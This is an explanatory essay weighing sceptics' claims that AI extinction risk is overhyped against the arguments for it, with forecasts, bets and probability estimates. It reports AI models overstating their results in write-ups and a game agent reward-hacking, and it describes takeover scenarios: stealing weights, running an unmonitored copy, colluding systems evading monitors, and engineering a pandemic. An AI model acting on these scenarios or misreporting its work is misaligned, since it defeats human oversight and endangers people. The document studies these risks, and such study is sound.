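# Is AI risk overhyped? The arguments of Andrew Ng, Marc Andreessen and Gary Marcus, and the replies to them

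## What the dispute is about

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. Many leading AI researchers, along with the heads of companies that build the most capable systems, have put this danger in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Sceptics, in the sense used here, think the danger is exaggerated, whatever they think of AI's usefulness. Three of the most prominent are Andrew Ng, Marc Andreessen and Gary Marcus, who disagree with one another almost as much as with the people they criticise. Ng and Andreessen expect enormous benefits from AI, while Marcus thinks companies are giving far too many people access to unreliable systems.

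People on both sides often switch between different dangers. Extinction, the narrowest kind of existential catastrophe, means the death of every human being. A takeover, or loss of control, means that AI systems gain power that people cannot take back, whether or not anyone dies. Near-term harms are the damage that present AI systems do or could do, such as fraud, bias, job loss, unsafe advice and military error. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn to predict text and are what today's chatbots are built on.

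### The three sceptics

Andrew Ng is a computer scientist who led the Google Brain research team at its founding and later ran an AI group of about 1,300 people as chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu. According to his website, he founded the training company DeepLearning.AI, chairs the online-course company Coursera and is a general partner at AI Fund, a venture capital firm. Fortune's *Amazon adds AI heavyweight Andrew Ng to board of directors* (2024) reports that he joined Amazon's board in April 2024. His businesses teach people to build AI and invest in companies that apply it, so rules that slowed the technology would probably cost him money.

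Marc Andreessen created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Shin, 2023). Guzman (2023) reports that AI is core to many of the startups Andreessen invests in. He is open about this, and closed his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", published on the firm's site, a16z, by promising to back as many AI engineers as he and his firm could.

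Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who writes the newsletter Marcus on AI. In his March 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he described himself as a scientist, bestselling author and entrepreneur. He believes that AI will need to return to symbolic reasoning, in which programs work with explicit rules, whereas language models learn patterns from text. That gives him a scientific stake in the dispute, because one of his best-known claims would be wrong if language models led to human-level intelligence.

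### The argument for existential risk

The argument for AI risk that Ng, Andreessen and Marcus wholly or partly reject has many versions. One of the starkest is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out their reasoning and its gaps. In outline, their argument has four steps.

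1. AI comes to surpass people at most tasks. On the way it would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most mental work, though definitions vary so much that Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the term. Beyond AGI lies superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. The aeroplane shows the reasoning: powered flight once looked out of reach, but physics permitted it, and Yudkowsky and Soares know of no physical law that keeps silicon below the brain. Companies have strong commercial reasons to try. Progress could also feed on itself, because an AI system able to do AI research could help to design its successor. The computer scientist I. J. Good described that loop in 1965, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), and called the result an "intelligence explosion".

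2. Its makers cannot yet set its goals reliably. Engineers do not write a language model's behaviour line by line. They arrange billions of numbers, the model's weights, and run an optimisation procedure that adjusts them over trillions of words of text. Nobody can read the finished numbers and work out everything the model will do. Training rewards good behaviour during training, and the drives that produce it may lead somewhere else in new surroundings. People's taste for ice cream is an example. Evolution favoured creatures that survived and reproduced, yet it left humans with cravings that a modern supermarket can turn against their health. Misalignment is the term for a system pursuing something other than what its makers or users intended. It has already happened on a small scale: researchers rewarded a program for points in a racing game, and it learned to go round in circles collecting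 points instead of racing to the finish.

3. Most goals give a capable system reasons to gain power and to resist being switched off. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence: very different goals supply the same reasons to gather resources and stay in operation. A chess program protects its queen because a player who keeps the queen wins more often, and it needs no fondness for the piece. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a machine "wants" things in this plain sense, without any claim about feelings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom carried the thought to an extreme in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined a machine with the sole goal of making paper clips, which takes resources from every other activity and then fights the people who try to stop it, since a disabled machine makes no paper clips. The thesis matters most for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps by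 using software tools, with little supervision.

4. So it could take control, or kill. A builder who clears a plot of land destroys the ants' nest on it without any ill will towards ants, and a superintelligence busy with its own projects might treat people the same way. If people resisted, Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to lose as surely as a cavalry regiment of 1825 would lose to a modern army. In the story they tell, an AI system steals its own weights, runs a copy that nobody monitors, gets access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. A takeover would complete the argument without a single death. Extinction asks for more, because the system must also have a reason and a way to kill everyone.

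Kraus found the argument vivid but unproven, and he mainly doubted steps 2 and 4. He argued that engineers at AI companies can halt the process, test the results and change course, which nobody could do with evolution. The companies must also sell useful products and obey the law. He added that intelligence is not the same as power. Laboratories could guard their weights better, and cheap language models could check a more capable system's outputs and messages for signs of malice. Other AI systems might also side with people against a rogue one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to steer those other systems either, so they might collude among themselves.

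A harder disagreement is over whether engineers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Kraus thinks they might. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any system weak enough to test without risk differs in kind from the first one strong enough to kill everyone, much as a spacecraft that passes its tests on Earth may still fail near Mars. Kraus does not see why the difference should be so sharp. Lessons from weaker systems should carry over at least in part if capability grows gradually, but they may not if it jumps.

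People often sum up their view of the whole chain as their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Kraus called such confidence premature, but he thought it equally premature for sceptics to declare victory, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

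### The two documents of 2023

Specialists had debated these arguments for years. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, with the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, warned that the long-term impact of AI depends on whether anyone can control it at all. Two documents in the spring of 2023 brought the dispute to the wider public.

The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety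 rules for outside auditors to check. The letter also asked for new regulators, legal liability for harm that AI causes and public money for safety research. It did not ask for a halt to AI development in general.

The pause letter drew 31,810 signatures. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the early signatories. The letter listed very different fears, from propaganda and the automation of jobs to nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, so people could sign it for different reasons. Marcus signed because he feared the wide use of unreliable AI, and he did not think superintelligence was imminent. A signature is therefore poor evidence of what the signatory thought about extinction.

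On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that urged the world to make it "a global priority" to reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction, and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders of Meta had not signed. The organisers said in a preamble that they wanted to open up discussion and that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The statement is good evidence that eminent people took the danger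 seriously, but it doesn't show which version of the argument had persuaded them, because it gives neither a mechanism nor a probability.

Ng answered on Twitter that he did not get it. He granted that AI brings bias, inaccurate outputs, job displacement and concentration of power, but he could not see how it could lead to extinction, according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'*. Andreessen published his essay on 6 June, a week after the statement. Both men also suspected the motives behind the alarm, arguing that large companies stood to gain from regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they should restrain.

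The dispute reached the US Senate on 6 December 2023, at a forum on "doomsday scenarios". Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, argued there that people should expect to lose control of very capable general AI (Bourgon, 2023, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*). Ng wrote that he saw no plausible path to human extinction (*Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*). His position has hardly changed. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put extinction back in the news. That month Ng called warnings of extinction science fiction and a public-relations wave meant to shape regulation, according to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*.

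### Which step each man denies

Ng mostly disputes the reasoning that leads from a misbehaving machine to human extinction. He told the senators that most arguments for extinction amount to "it could happen", and that nobody can prove a negative. He wanted Fermi estimates instead, which split a question into steps and multiply together a rough guess for each. He has also treated the danger as far off, since about 2015 according to Brookings.

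Andreessen rejects an earlier step in the argument. He holds that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and something without goals can hardly have the wrong ones or seek power to achieve them. But he accepts that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will misuse AI, and he names Chinese dominance of the technology as the greatest risk.

Marcus accepts more of the argument than Ng or Andreessen does. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually. He denies that large language models will lead to superintelligence, and he has never seen a convincing explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. In his 2023 essay, he pointed out that much of the literature equates AI risk, the danger from AI in general, with AGI risk, the danger from superintelligent machines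 beyond human control. In the near term, he was worried about what he called "MAI risk", the danger from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely deployed.

| | What he denies | What he grants | What "overhyped" means for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | That step 4 is plausible, or step 1 near | Particular uses of AI can do serious harm | The chance is too small and remote to deserve such attention |
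| Andreessen | Steps 2 and 3, because machines have no goals | People will use AI to do bad things | The fear rests on a mistake about what a machine is |
| Marcus | That present systems lead to step 1, and that extinction follows at step 4 | Superintelligence will probably come, and control over today's AI is weak | Extinction is the wrong disaster to fear |

"Overhyped" therefore covers three different claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others. An experiment in which an AI system worked to prevent its own shutdown would be strong evidence against Andreessen's claim. Ng could still reply that other AI systems would raise the alarm, and Marcus could reply that a system that resists shutdown is still very far from killing eight billion people.

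## Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars: is it too early to worry?

Ng made his best-known remark about AI risk in 2015, when he was at Baidu. He told an interviewer that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said people might colonise Mars one day, and hundreds of years from now they might be dying of its pollution, but nobody can work on that productively today. In the interview, published by Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, Ng guessed that evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away. He worried more about jobs, because he expected smarter machines to displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers.

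Ng repeated the comparison in 2016 on the question-and-answer site Quora, in a post that HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*. "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" he wrote, this time without giving a figure in centuries. In 2015 he had been explaining his own choice of what to work on, but now he complained that fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policy makers to misallocate resources to "a phantom".

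### The argument behind the comparison

Spelled out, the comparison rests on three premises:

1. Dangerous AI is very far off.
2. Nobody can do anything useful about it yet.
3. Effort spent on it now comes at the expense of nearer problems, such as job loss.

Ng concludes that people should leave the danger for later. Its being far in the future isn't enough to justify that, since governments sensibly bury nuclear waste with later centuries in mind. He also needs the premise that useful work is impossible today. Without that premise, some spending on a distant catastrophe could be worthwhile even if job loss deserved more funding.

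Ng's word "evil" makes the danger sound stranger than it is, since a very capable system with the wrong goal would be enough.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Ng in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and in an article based on it, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that the right time to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as how far away the danger is. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would call it too soon to worry or wait until 2068 to start on a defence.

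If the danger is *D* years away and a remedy takes *P* years, the latest safe time to start is *D* − *P* years from now. If dangerous AI is 20 years away and the remedy takes 25, the work should have begun five years ago. If the danger is 200 years away and the remedy still takes 25, the work can wait 175 years, and Ng is right to work on something else.

Ng could reply that early work is slow, because engineers cannot study systems that do not exist yet. Suppose that research will go twice as fast ten years from now as it does today. A team that starts today does ten of the 25 years' work in its first decade and the remaining fifteen in seven and a half years, so it finishes after 17.5 years. A team that waits ten years finishes after 22.5, which is too late for a danger 20 years off. The numbers are invented, but they show that Ng's argument needs a strong premise about useful work, because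 waiting causes no delay only if work done today contributes nothing.

Russell also thought Mars was the wrong comparison. Worrying about crowding there sounds absurd because nobody is about to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments are already putting enormous resources into making AI more capable. Russell's closer comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat on arrival. A colony would become overpopulated only after a long period of success, but without air the first settlers would die on the first day. So Ng and Russell also disagree about when in the development of AI the danger begins. If it begins with the first system that is more capable than people, the preparation has to be done before that system exists.

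Russell wrote in Scientific American that there were probably decades in which to plan for superintelligence, so his concern did not depend on its being close. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had treated such long timelines as reassuring. He surveyed experts, found that many expected superintelligence in "more than 25 years", and classed such dates as beyond the foreseeable horizon. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, replied that a catastrophe more than 25 years away can still be worth preventing. It added that the same survey could have supported the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

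At least one line of research suggests that there was useful work to do when Ng gave his interview in 2015. Two years later, Paul Christiano and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. OpenAI later used the same approach to make language models follow instructions. Ng might fairly say that this was ordinary engineering on existing systems, and it has not solved the problem of giving a machine reliable goals. But it was productive work on getting machines to do what people want, and it was done when Ng thought the danger might be centuries away.

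### Ng's estimate of the distance

In 2016, Ng based his confidence on the limits of supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled. Almost all the value of AI then came from this method, and the supply of labelled data limited what it could do. He found other methods exciting, especially unsupervised learning, which needs no labels. Everyone hoped for a breakthrough there, he wrote, but "none of us can predict when there will be one". Ng was right that the need for labelled data was an obstacle, and language models later made much of their progress by learning to predict ordinary text that nobody had labelled.

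His more recent estimates are much shorter. In February 2026 he said that AGI was decades away, according to Fast Company's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026). He means a demanding kind of AGI that can perform any intellectual task a person can, and PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* gives learning to drive as one of his examples. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, since in 2015 he was estimating when AI might turn evil, and he sidestepped a question about what AI would be like in 40 years. Still, few people would think it absurd to prepare for something due in decades, and the worked example above used 20 years.

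Ng has also proposed a way to find out when AGI arrives. In his New Year letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he complained that businesses promise AGI within a few quarters by quietly lowering the standard for what counts. He thought this misled both students, who avoid whole fields of study, and chief executives deciding what to invest in. His "Turing-AGI Test" gives a computer the tools of a remote worker, including a browser and video calls. A judge designs several days of work, not disclosed in advance, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls with feedback. The computer passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person. Ng thought every system might fail, and said this would be good because it would deflate a possible investment bubble.

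### Marcus's forecasts and bets

Marcus also thinks AGI is some way off, because he thinks the industry is taking the wrong approach. In a 2012 New Yorker article he wrote of deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, that a better ladder "doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". In December 2025 he called language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he wrote that AGI will come, "just not soon", and that it will take new ideas and hybrid systems in which a language model is one tool among several.

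Marcus thinks AGI is not close, but he rejects Ng's conclusion that it is therefore too early to worry. In the same essay, he wrote that even a 5 percent chance that he was wrong about the limits of language models would be reason to start preparing at once. He argued that the world needs a treaty on AI and that treaties tend to take a decade. Russell makes the same point about preparation time.

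Marcus has put dates on his view and offered money on it, so it is easier to check than Ng's.

| When | Forecast or bet | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Offers Elon Musk a bet against AGI by 2029, with a pool of $500,000 | Musk did not reply; the date is still ahead |
| April 2024 | Offers Musk a bet against AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 | Musk did not reply; his forecast failed |
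| December 2024 | Bets Miles Brundage that AI will not manage 8 of 10 set tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |
| Start of 2025 | No AGI in 2025, and no system able to do more than 4 of the 10 tasks | Correct |
| End of 2025 | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| September 2026 | Doubts Musk's forecast of superhuman AI for everything digital by the end of 2027, and says he offered him $1 million | Musk did not reply; the date is still ahead |

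The 2022 offer set five tests, and AI would have to pass three of them. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) lists the tests as following a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. In 2024 an investor offered to raise the stakes to $10 million, as Marcus recounted in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*.

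Marcus (2025) made the forecasts for 2025 in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*. An outside review, *2025 in AI predictions*, judged his forecast about the ten tasks correct and Musk's forecast mostly false, but noted that AI's uneven abilities make such forecasts hard to score. By his own count, Marcus got sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions right. That is a good short-term record, and much better than Musk's. But someone who predicts each year that AGI will not arrive that year will be right every year until it does, so the record is weak evidence about the 2030s.

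The bet with Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, is the most informative. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000. At those odds, the bet is worth making for Brundage only if he thinks he has more than a 91 percent chance of winning (20 divided by 22), while Marcus needs only a 9 percent chance. In January 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

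Three of the ten tasks are very hard: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage can't win the bet on the other seven alone, so AI must do at least one of these three. That makes the bet a poor measure of whether AI has become dangerous, because a system could do most office work and Marcus could still win.

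On 2 September 2026, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus counted "approximately zero" of the ten tasks as solved. This was a harsh count, and developments in mathematics soon made it harder to defend.

### What AI can do in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude models. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community has verified it. A week before the announcement, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, as Yudkowsky pointed out in a comment that Zvi (2026) quotes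 in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Earlier, in October, OpenAI had released 372 mathematics papers from an internal model. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of them, but expected some once people had absorbed the ideas. Daniel Litt, the mathematician whose concerns had led Marcus and Brundage to soften the proof-translation task in their bet, had already conceded a bet of his own. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* (2026) reports that he had bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal.

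Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived, and he doubted that the method would carry over to other fields. He pointed out that Alpöge had guided the system for months, so AI had not done it alone. The work also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had spent years building. Medicine and business have no comparable resource. Marcus compared the proof to the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which amazed people but did not carry over to much else. Human guidance also matters for the Brundage bet, whose task of making a great discovery allows very little of it.

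Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts. He thought the methods should work for anything that a computer can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that checkable answers gave the machine its advantage, but they disagree about how much of the world has them.

Freelance work is a useful test of this because no proof checker exists for it. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The index resembles Ng's proposed test, though its projects are fixed in advance and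 his would not be. AI still fails on most of the projects, so this result does not amount to AGI by Ng's definition. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the comparison to Deep Blue, which improved only at chess as it was developed to beat Kasparov.

There is also direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's main index of capability had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval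 of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

The estimate is uncertain. Other ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Still, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

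A test by the research group Epoch AI, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), points the other way. Models were asked to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and were given thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

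This is a problem for Yudkowsky's prediction, because a training method is the kind of thing a computer can test. It does not contradict METR, since AI can make a laboratory much faster by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the best ideas. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in mathematics, where human researchers set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. This evidence does not prove that AGI will arrive within a year or two, but anyone who defends Ng's "decades" now has to explain what will slow progress down.

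### Whether anyone can predict a ceiling

AI may run into a limit. The psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued about this in open letters in the autumn of 2026. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) argues that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity that can be extended from animals to clever humans and on to an all-knowing machine. He holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

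In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October that he needed no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that the series will pass human beings at some point. He accepted that progress must level off eventually, but saw "no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point". He also argued that the abilities of AI systems are less separate than Pinker suggests, because across generations the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training for either.

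Alexander then noted that in 2023 Pinker had observed that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and had doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". Marcus had made similar observations about GPT-2 and GPT-3, which failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two. Later models could do these sums. Marcus replies that developers fix the published examples while the general weakness remains. That suspicion was reasonable when the examples were simple sums, but it is much weaker now that models help to prove previously unproved theorems.

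People who expect superintelligence soon also have a forecasting record. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which a superintelligent system kills nearly everyone. On 23 November, Pinker (2026) pointed out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander and his co-authors had named 2027 as their most likely year, and that 2027 was about six weeks away. He acknowledged that their median estimates were somewhat later. Neither man has a method for predicting when superintelligence will arrive, and Alexander's argument does not depend on having one.

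Pinker's point about experiment is the most promising reason to expect a slowdown. Mathematicians don't need laboratories, but a drug trial takes years however clever its designer is. The need for experiments could hold AI back for a long time in biology or robotics. It would slow AI research less, since most experiments there run on computers, and rapid progress in that field would matter most for the danger Ng calls remote.

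Putting off the work is safe only if the danger is known to be distant, so the possibility of a limit isn't enough to support Ng's argument. One commenter made this point in 2015 in a forum thread about the Mars remark, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"). The commenter explained that MIRI's position was that nobody should be confident of having all the time they need, and never that superintelligence would come soon.

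## Ng's estimate of one in ten million

Unlike his comparison with Mars, the estimate Ng gave the US Senate in December 2023 does not depend on dangerous AI being very far off. It covers the next 100 years, and his own forecast of AGI in "decades" probably falls within that period.

Shortly after the extinction statement, Ng wrote in a newsletter piece called *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023) that he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, because he respected some of the people who were worried. He promised to talk to a few people who might explain the danger, and to report back. In December he told the senators that he had spoken with many of the leading voices on the question and had not changed his mind. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who take the danger seriously, gave statements at the same forum, according to the US Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan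 Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*.

### The three guesses

Ng thought that averaging people's opinions was a poor way to measure the risk, and he offered the senators a Fermi estimate instead. For an AI takeover that ends in extinction, he guessed as follows:

1. One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity, deliberately or by accident. Someone might ask it to reduce carbon emissions, for example, and it might decide that killing people was the best way. Ng put this at less than 0.1 percent, because advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm.
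2. Other leading AI systems fail to notice the rogue and raise the alarm or stop it. Ng put this at less than 1 percent, because companies, universities and society at large are getting better at identifying AI risks.
3. The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, perhaps by getting hold of nuclear weapons or by manipulating people into using them. He put this at less than 1 percent too, because such weapons have safeguards and because killing every human being probably requires making the Earth uninhabitable.

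The product is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and said some of its assumptions were debatable, such as that the rogue AI would be one of the top systems. He wanted Congress to fund government agencies to make such estimates properly, but he still believed the risk was "vanishingly small."

He also explained why other people arrive at higher numbers. Nobody can prove that AI won't kill everyone, he wrote, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find and destroy us. Ng argued that people also overestimate rare disasters, so if the true chance of a catastrophe were 0.0001 percent, they would tend to give a higher figure. He quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who observed that someone asked about a tsunami hitting California will picture one and then exaggerate its probability.

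Both points are fair, but neither helps show how large the risk is. Ng's critics don't need proof, because a probability is enough to act on, and Ng gave one himself. According to Margin Notes' *Chapter 30*, a summary of Kahneman's chapter on rare events, people give too much weight to the rare events that catch their attention and ignore the rest. Extinction from AI has had plenty of attention since 2023, so Ng may well be right that people give it too much weight, but correcting for that by a factor of many thousands would be odd.

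After the forum, Ng tried and failed to persuade ChatGPT to "kill us all", as Thubron reported in *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat*. This is reassuring about that chatbot, but it is much weaker evidence for the first guess, which has to cover every leading system built in a century. Suppose companies build ten a year, or a thousand in all. For the total risk to stay at 0.1 percent, each system can have only about a one-in-a-million chance of going rogue. If each had a 0.1 percent chance and the cases were independent, the chance of at least one rogue would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 percent.

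### Why the guesses depend on one another

Call Ng's three steps A, B and C. The probability that all three happen is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

So the second number should be the chance that other AI systems fail to detect a rogue system, given that a leading one has already gone rogue. In that case, safety training has failed without the system's developers noticing. Other companies train their systems in similar ways on similar data, so those systems could have the same fault.

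Suppose two other systems are watching for a rogue system, and each would miss it one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it one time in a hundred, which is Ng's figure. If they have the same blind spot, both miss it one time in ten, and a third or fourth watcher built the same way adds nothing. The systems could also cooperate with each other, which would be worse. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, pointed out that copies of one system may coordinate much better than groups of people can, and that systems with fairly different goals might even work together against humans (Carlsmith, 2021, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*).

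Ng's third guess has better support. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, led a small team that asked only whether AI could kill everyone if it tried, and did not estimate a probability. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), he wrote that launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. He added that engineered pathogens or a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could possibly kill everyone, but that this would be immensely difficult.

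Vermeer's team also concluded that the AI would have to persuade people to help and hide its actions for long enough to succeed. A system that could do this would also be good at getting past Ng's second step, so success at one step makes success at the next more likely. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on these dangers, replied to RAND that an AI already in control could carry out a slow plan that would never work against a functioning government.

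Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives a real example of a forecaster neglecting such links. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 percent chance and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump then passed four of them. By Silver's numbers he had a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74 percent. His early wins were evidence that Silver had misjudged the race as a whole. In the same way, a leading AI system with a goal of wiping out humanity would be evidence that Ng had misjudged how well people control AI, and Ng would have to raise his other two guesses.

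The result is very sensitive to these changes. If the first step has a 10 percent chance, the second 30 percent and the third 20 percent, the product is 0.6 percent, 60,000 times Ng's figure. All three probabilities are still below 50 percent, though they are only illustrations and have no better evidence behind them than Ng's.

### The chance that the whole calculation is wrong

Even a careful estimate may rest on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for very small probabilities. If X is the catastrophe and A now means that the argument is sound, then

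P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

They imagined a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the case in which the argument is flawed.

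Someone who has 90 percent confidence in Ng's calculation and gives the other 10 percent to an estimate of 5 percent would get a combined figure of 0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.5 percent. Replacing Ng's one in ten million with zero would still give about 0.5 percent. To keep the combined figure down to twice Ng's, this person would have to believe that the chance of Ng's calculation being wrong was no more than one in 500,000, and few arguments deserve that much confidence. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that biomedical journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if they all got as much scrutiny as the top journals. Those papers had gone through review, whereas Ng's calculation rests on three guesses whose assumptions he called debatable.

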